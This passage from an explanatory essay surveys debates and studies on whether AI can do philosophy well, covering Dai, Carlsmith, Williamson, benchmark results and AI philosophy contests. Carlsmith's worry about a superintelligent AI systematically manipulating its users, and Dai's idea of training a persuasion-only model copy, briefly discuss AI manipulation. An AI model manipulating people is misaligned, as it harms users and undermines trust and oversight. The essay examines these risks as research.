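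He considers disposition the harder part. An AI may know exactly how people would extend their ethics and still reason differently. Carlsmith regards this mostly as an instance of the wider problem of getting good conceptual research out of AI when no experiment or formal method can easily check it. But he sees reasons philosophy might be harder than other conceptual research. Nobody can check a forecast about the next decade today, but people can grade shorter or older forecasts and learn which methods work. Ethics never produces such results, and even a consensus among philosophers could be wrong. This is the answer missing from Dai's reply to the sceptical commenter. A general method for training AI on hard-to-judge work could use checkable results in other fields, but not in ethics.

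Carlsmith is less worried than Dai about the dangers. He argues that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster, and that an AI that is unsure can often ask. He doesn't think anyone has to know the answers to the big philosophical questions now, as long as people take the next few steps well.

Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. Suppose a superintelligent AI wants to avoid manipulating its user but can predict how the user will react to anything it says. It could ask whether some kind of influence is acceptable, but if the answer depends on the wording, it has to decide what counts as manipulation before it can choose how to ask. Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation could be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He also expects the problem to arise while people are still using AI for alignment research, so they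 can't leave it for later. One reader replied that a world facing this problem would be "absurdly dangerous", and asked whether Carlsmith thought a pause would be ideal but impossible.

Dai thought the essay understated the difficulties, and listed five:

- Human examples and ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and philosophy has no ultimate standard that anyone can trust to check them against.
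- Human ratings do not seem safe once a superhuman system is optimising for them.
- Scalable oversight, a group of methods meant to let people judge work that they could not judge unaided, had produced underwhelming public results and seems to face special difficulties in philosophy.
- AI may look philosophically competent without having learned all the important parts of human philosophy in time.
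- People disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong, even within a single tradition. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everybody else or have AI reproduce the whole range of traditions in some form, and Dai finds neither acceptable.

Better methods could at least partly answer the first four objections, so the disagreement over them is largely empirical. The fifth would remain even if training worked perfectly, because it concerns what the training should aim at. Carlsmith partly anticipated it by comparing the question of whose philosophy AI should do to the question of whose values it should have, though he leaves both open. He describes reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their intuitions and general principles until the two fit together, as typical of philosophers, but another reader warned against building this method into the definition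 of human-like philosophy.

Dai feared that it would be too late to pause once AI had overtaken people in most areas but still lagged in philosophy. He later saw one narrow way out: the AI systems themselves might realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand the strategic implications. He expects AI to lack this awareness by default too, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to fix than philosophical incompetence. The companies would still have to listen to their AI systems, and would still face pressure from investors.

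### Is philosophy a science?

Much of Dai's pessimism comes from exceptionalism about philosophy, the view that philosophy's methods differ from those of the sciences more than the sciences' methods differ from one another. Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, rejects this view. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a LessWrong post, explains his position and applies it to AI.

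Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. He usually argues by trying to show that an alleged difference between philosophy and the sciences is insubstantial or misdescribes one of them. He suggests that theoretical physics might be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. Philosophers who study knowledge are interested in knowledge itself, much as ornithologists are interested in birds and not in the word "bird". Philosophy also advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre.

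If he is right, AI that can use the methods of science should also be able to use those of philosophy, because the two overlap so much. Many copies of an AI could also work on small philosophical problems in parallel, as they could in science. The post's author still thinks Dai is more likely to be right, though without much confidence.

Dai responded by asking what in philosophy compares with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program able to produce the observations so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can run the method in full, but it gives a precise account of what learning from evidence could mean. Logic and set theory play a similar role in mathematics. Dai thinks these accounts exist because people understand science and mathematics much better than philosophy. In his view, this understanding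 also helps people make faster progress in those fields and helps developers make AI better at them. He asked why, if philosophy is just another science, our understanding of it lags so far behind.

His challenge is more convincing for mathematics than for natural science. Formal logic lets a computer check a proof, which gives AI an exact feedback signal. Developers can't run Solomonoff induction to score a model's chemistry, but AI can get better at chemistry because experiments have results. The lack of such results may therefore be a bigger problem for philosophy than the lack of a formal theory. A commenter in an earlier thread about Williamson similarly argued that AI systems that decided that 2 + 2 = 5 would not get far, but that if they adopted a mistaken morality, only people could stop them, and only while people still had the power to. Williamson has argued that experiments do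 not separate science from philosophy either. He may be right, since mathematicians seldom experiment, but they do have proofs that can be checked.

Another commenter in that thread defined philosophy as whatever is left once the problems with known methods have moved into their own fields, as happened with logic and physics. This makes philosophy exceptionally hard almost by definition. It would still look hard after AI had answered many of the questions that people now call philosophical, because those questions would no longer count as philosophy. It seems more useful to ask how well AI can answer particular questions, such as how an AI should respond to threats or which beings deserve moral concern.

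Humans provide some evidence on whether technical and philosophical skill go together. When someone suggested to Dai that intelligence and careful thinking might explain success at both, he answered that cryptographers have plenty of these traits and mostly aren't particularly good philosophers. However, few cryptographers have tried philosophy, and Dai considers their lack of interest a philosophical mistake in itself. Language models, by contrast, have at least been trained on philosophical writing.

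One reply to the debate rejected the idea of philosophy that Dai and Williamson share. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that philosophy should clarify and criticise language, not build general theories. Language models are already good at clarifying and criticising writing, and their makers have strong commercial reasons to improve them further. They could make people wiser one at a time by clearing up their confusions. If this is all there is to philosophy, AI is already close to being competent at it by default. But Dai's worry would remain under another name, because an AI threatened by a rival would still have to decide whether to give in, however clearly it could describe the choice.

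### The evolution argument and a forecast

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog sees human evolution as a reason for optimism. Solving Newcomb's problem gave nobody a reproductive advantage, but evolution favoured a general ability to reason because it was useful, and philosophical ability came with it. Superintelligence may need a similar general ability, which might then work for philosophy too. Developers can also aim directly at philosophical skill, which evolution never did.

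The argument assumes that people have philosophical knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we plausibly know, for example, that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, is not the right moral view. The comparison will do little to reassure anyone who doubts that we know such things. The essay also says that reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent, in which case an AI that started from the wrong intuitions could stay wrong. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI might or might not become philosophically competent by default, and gives about 60% odds that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't estimate when.

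The human case also fits Dai's fears fairly well. Humans evolved enough intelligence to get from stone tools to nuclear weapons, but philosophers still argue about questions the ancient Greeks asked. The human case gives some reason to expect AI to develop philosophical ability by default, but none to expect that ability to keep pace with technology.

In an October 2024 comment on Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Will Aldred gave a 30 or 40% chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent without its developers trying hard to give it this competence in particular. His estimate is conditional on successful intent alignment, which means that the AI is trying to do what people want it to do. He roughly defined "philosophically competent" as not causing an existential catastrophe through philosophical incompetence. Read literally, his estimate therefore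 implies a 60 or 70% chance of such a catastrophe if developers make no special effort.

Aldred based his estimate mostly on Dai's writings, so it is not independent support for Dai. He also pointed to OpenAI's o1, then the leading language model, which did far better in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus and chemistry, than in free-response writing. That was evidence about only one model in 2024. The community on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 27% chance that AI philosophical competence would be "solved" five years after artificial general intelligence arrives, though Aldred advised taking it "with a lump of salt".

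In his answer to Aldred, Cotton-Barratt distinguished weak from strong philosophical competence. Weak competence is skill at complex empirical questions whose answers nobody can yet test, such as whether a planned AI system would do something that informed people would consider terrible. Strong competence covers all philosophical questions, including metaethics. He expects AI to have some weak competence by the time it approaches strong superintelligence, because the skill is useful and developers can select for it. They can give a model questions whose answers only they know and see which training methods lead it to reason well.

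Disagreement about weak competence is therefore mostly empirical, and experiments of this kind could narrow it. Disagreement about strong competence is partly about what philosophy is, because people who dispute whether metaethical questions have correct answers will also dispute what it would mean for an AI to be good at them. Cotton-Barratt thought he might be a little more hopeful than Aldred that strong competence would grow out of weak competence, but he was still "pretty worried" that it would not.

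## How well does AI do philosophy now, and how could anyone tell?

In a three-year study, AI's answers to philosophical questions overtook philosophy professors' answers in 2025. For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) recruited sixteen Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students. Each year the group submitted the questions it thought would best distinguish people from AI. Eleven professors answered one question each, and an OpenAI model answered every question. The group then graded the unlabelled answers from 1 to 5 using its own rubric.

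| Year | Model | AI's average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on all six parts of the rubric. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6).

Yet in interviews the graders insisted that AI lacked originality. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, quotes the study's conclusion that the graders drew sharper boundaries around genuine philosophy as they came to recognise AI's formal competence. This may be prejudice, but one participant who had challenged a model's argument about free will reported that the model only repeated its earlier points or brought in an irrelevant theory. The grading could not have picked up that weakness, because a model that writes a single answer never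 has to defend it against an objection.

The comparison may also make AI look better than it is. Nine of the sixteen graders were students at the start, and each participant received only 40 yuan a year, so the professors had little reason to work hard on their answers. Removing the labels also doesn't completely hide the source. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written the justification for a choice, and they were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time.

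### Telling good objections from bad ones

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models judge arguments. The researchers collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind, and rated each critique by hand. Earlier tests, including a 2024 set of questions on Newcomb-like problems, mostly measured whether a model knew what a given theory recommends or which theory it preferred. The researchers wanted to measure judgement instead, and they thought people could often agree on whether an objection works even when they disagree about the conclusion.

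One text in the collection is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of her beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports a belief, and three human raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The human raters much preferred a critique of the second premise, which assumes that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

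The team compared models on pairs of critiques of the same text. If a human rates two critiques 0.9 and 0.2, a model that ranks them in the wrong order gets an error of 0.7, and one that ranks them correctly gets 0. Random ratings had an average error of 0.173. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 did little better, at 0.152, while GPT-5 reached 0.080. On a second measure, which compares the ratings themselves, GPT-5 still did worse than the experts. Its ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.208 on average, while Oesterheld's differed by 0.139 on the same critiques.

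The steady improvement from older to newer models supports the idea that philosophical competence will come by default. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with it, which fits Dai's view better. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. However, most of their comparisons switch the reasoning on and off within one model, so they don't measure how the training changed the model itself. The two best judges, GPT-5 and o3-pro, were both reasoning models.

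The scores may also overstate the models' ability. The team's own long critiques were almost always strong, while the model-written ones were disproportionately weak, so a model could do fairly well just by recognising the style. The test covers no model released after 2025.

### Simulated philosophers

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had seven models play the parts of 277 real philosophers. Each model received a philosopher's professional profile and answered questions from the PhilPapers survey, a large poll of philosophers' views. The real philosophers' answers to a question varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher on ten of the hundred questions.

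The models also exaggerated the link between philosophers' specialisms and their views. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the simulations the difference averaged 69 points.

Part of this uniformity probably comes from the method. Shi and Haupt used a setting that makes a model choose its most likely answer every time. If 60% of a certain kind of philosopher accept a view, a model that estimates this share correctly will still simulate all of them as accepting it. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), an earlier experiment, found that simulated groups came within about 9% of the average views of real physicists and philosophers of science, but a model can get the average nearly right and still lose most of the disagreement.

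Imitating philosophers is a different skill from reasoning well, so these results provide little evidence about philosophical competence. They do make it less attractive for developers to avoid choosing between traditions by having AI reproduce the whole range of human philosophy, because that range could shrink without anyone intending it.

### The dispute over AI-written papers

Philosophers who have talked to the models have different impressions of their level. Bentham's Bulldog rates their answers above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students and professionals. Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024) takes its title from a remark by Rebecca Lowe, who has a philosophy PhD and was writing about OpenAI's o1. She added that many of her conversations with professional philosophers had been much more philosophical than her chats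 with the model. Neither writer claims to have measured the models' ability.

AI-written philosophy has reached the journals. Max Noichl, in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms one accepts. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. Some are easy to spot. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), Graham Harman described reviewing an article in which at least half the sentences were little more than lists of terms.

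Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks journals should reject papers written by AI. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* sets out his argument. Readers have little time, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve their attention, and knowing that an expert chose the words gives them some. He thinks this would hold even if an AI had produced exactly the same text. He also thinks that human experts think better than language models, and that approving a sentence on the page takes far less thought than writing one.

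Dale Miller replied that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. Eli Alshanetsky objected that nobody can verify human authorship, so a rule requiring it would depend on pledges and editors' hunches. A third commenter had fed half-written papers to Claude and sometimes couldn't follow its reasoning. The commenter had always assumed that a hard passage by a human would make sense with enough effort, but couldn't assume that with Claude. This makes good AI philosophy harder to recognise in practice, because a reader may work hard to understand a passage before finding out that it is empty.

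In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman objects to AI doing philosophy at all. Some of his colleagues had argued by analogy that nobody would care how researchers found a cure for cancer as long as it worked. He answers that philosophy will never produce a body of agreed truths, and that it is closer to literature, where it matters whose voice one is hearing. A reader replied that philosophers do accumulate another kind of result, knowledge of which arguments fail and why. Much of this work is trying one objection or variant after another, which the reader expected AI to excel at.

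### The contrast with mathematics

In the Daily Nous discussion of Schwitzgebel's argument, one commenter suggested that if an AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, the proof would be worth reading. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. Nothing comparable has happened in philosophy, where no AI has settled whether people have free will or what to do in Newcomb's problem.

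No human has settled those questions either, so this contrast alone doesn't show that AI lags in philosophy. A fairer test compares AI with the best people in each field. In mathematics, AI has contributed to results that the best mathematicians had failed to reach for more than a century. In philosophy, the most favourable evidence is that graders, many of them students, preferred AI's short answers to those of some professors. In the less favourable evidence, AI did worse than doctoral students. AI therefore seems to lag in philosophy, but the size of the lag is very uncertain, especially because the published tests used models that were at least a year old by the end of 2026.

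The apparent lag might still be due to poor measurement. If an AI had written a philosophical work as important as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, philosophers might take decades to agree that it had. But this explanation doesn't really compete with Dai's, because the difficulty of recognising success is part of his argument. If he is right, AI's philosophical ability should both lag behind its other abilities and be hard to measure.

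### Whose standard of good philosophy?

People who share a style of argument can score philosophy fairly consistently. Cooper and colleagues had up to six people rate the same 52 critiques and then spend seven or eight hours discussing their differences. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and only three stayed large. The most common causes were different readings of a text and different ideas of how much detail a refutation needs. Models do worse where people disagree. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared human and model labels on fourteen tendencies in legal reasoning, and models agreed most with people on the same five tendencies where people agreed most with each other. A model's low score on the other nine may be due as much to the question as to the model.

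Agreement is much harder between traditions. The Forum commenter who raised the quarrel between analytic philosophers and phenomenologists under *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* imagined a language model that wrote everything in the style of Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher known for taking apart the hidden assumptions in texts. Analytic philosophers would reject its work, and a committed phenomenologist would reject an analytic exchange just as firmly. Citing dozens of analytic authors wouldn't persuade the phenomenologist, because the two sides also disagree about what counts as successful communication. ChatGPT already seemed analytic by default to the commenter, whose friends in continental philosophy disliked this.

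Dai's partial plan is to work out what people are really doing when they do each kind of philosophy, probably using analytic methods, and then use that knowledge to decide what to do next. He hopes the dispute might then resolve itself, or at least that people would be better placed to deal with it. But a follower of Derrida has little reason to accept an analytic account of Derrida's work. The commenter had already argued that nobody could claim to have solved metaphilosophy with assertions that don't persuade non-analytic thinkers.

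In the same thread, Dai suggested that developers could train a copy of a model purely to persuade, then use the differences between the copy and the original to make a model rely less on persuasive tricks. This might work if persuasion and good reasoning are represented separately in a model. But sound arguments are persuasive too, so the correction might also remove some of what makes the model's arguments sound.

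### Checking and finding

One participant in the online discussion of Williamson's views used chess to argue that checking an answer isn't always much easier than finding it. Checking whether a move is the best one is no easier than finding the best move. People often assume that checking is much easier, which would let philosophers judge AI's work even after AI had become better at philosophy than they are.

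Checking whether a chess move is best is about as hard as finding the best move. A position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, so anyone who could quickly check whether a move was best could find the best one by checking them all. But to check a move, a player has to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. For chess on boards of any size, the work of both checking and finding grows exponentially with the size of the board. Philosophy may be similar, since each answer to an objection can draw new objections.

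A critic replied that "I tried all the other moves" isn't useful knowledge, since nobody can generalise from it. The critic added that neither people nor AI should base decisions on philosophy if it is still at the stage of endless arguments and counterarguments, and asked for one example of useful knowledge that isn't far easier to verify than to acquire. This is a reasonable standard for adding to human knowledge, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide before the arguments end.

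Chess also gives some reason for hope, since programs play far better than people although nobody can prove what the best opening move is. They can improve without such a proof because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A philosophical argument has no such result, and this may matter more than the number of possible replies.

### Building a ladder, or borrowing from science

Bentham's Bulldog describes two plans for getting good philosophy out of AI without a final answer to check it against. In the first, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to train systems that are somewhat better than the graders. Those systems grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. For example, many philosophers can see that Derek Parfit's work on ethics is excellent,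 though few could match it.

That advantage may run out at some level. The essay also admits that philosophical skill may not lead to truth, since the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers despite disagreeing. Mistakes could also accumulate. If each round had a 5% chance of rewarding a persuasive error that all later judges inherited, ten rounds would carry about a 40% chance of at least one such error. The essay proposes building several ladders and trusting the conclusions they converge on, but systems trained on much the same texts could converge on the same mistake.

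The researcher Carl Shulman proposed the second plan. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to simple general theories. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best.

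Shulman's plan makes up for the lack of feedback in philosophy by using feedback from other fields, but the methods that work best there may not work best in philosophy. Two systems could forecast elections and predict experiments equally well, yet disagree about whether the suffering of insects matters, and their records would give no reason to prefer either. Bentham's Bulldog grants that in ethics the right starting intuitions may be essential. The finding that extra reasoning hardly improved models' judgement of critiques is also a small warning, if Cooper and colleagues are right about its cause. The plan works better where a philosophical mistake is an ordinary failure of reasoning, such as ignoring evidence or neglecting scale.

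### Who is working on it?

In early 2024 Dai wrote that he didn't think he had ever heard a professional philosopher publicly worry that AI might be relatively incompetent at philosophy. That is no longer true. Bradford Saad, an Oxford philosopher, studies the risk that AI agents will cause catastrophes through philosophical errors. He commented on entries in the contest covered by AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Dai withdrew from judging the contest because of timing. AI companies have also brought in some philosophers, including Carlsmith at Anthropic.

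*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype tool that Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It coordinates AI tasks that look up sources, construct arguments and raise objections, and it records each argument's premises and how they support the conclusion. For now it handles philosophical questions about AI research. It can also use Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. This would catch invalid arguments, but it wouldn't have helped with Aunt Dahlia's argument, which is valid. Her critics were arguing about what the premises mean.

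The most direct test so far is the AI Philosophy Competition, which Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell organised with funding from Forethought. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to do most of the writing, and each entry had to include a report on how the essay was made. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Kenny Easwaran. The top prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

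AI agents could also enter if a human custodian gave a real name and email address. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026) reports that an agent calling itself Clips emailed him about this rule after generating an essay of about 2,300 words.

*AI Philosophy Competition*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, points out that the competition's judges tend to work in fairly technical fields, where language models might be expected to do better. A strong winning essay would therefore be weaker evidence of AI's ability in ethics than in formal work. Entrants could also generate many essays and submit the best, and the prize would then partly reward human taste. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader predicted that the winning methods would mostly patch flaws that AI companies will fix anyway, but hoped for methods that would still improve AI's philosophy in five years.

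A second contest may allow a better comparison. Weinberg (2026), in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*, announces a one-time prize in the philosophy of mind that permits but doesn't require AI assistance. Entrants must remove anything that would reveal whether they used AI, so judges may have to compare assisted and unassisted papers without knowing which are which.
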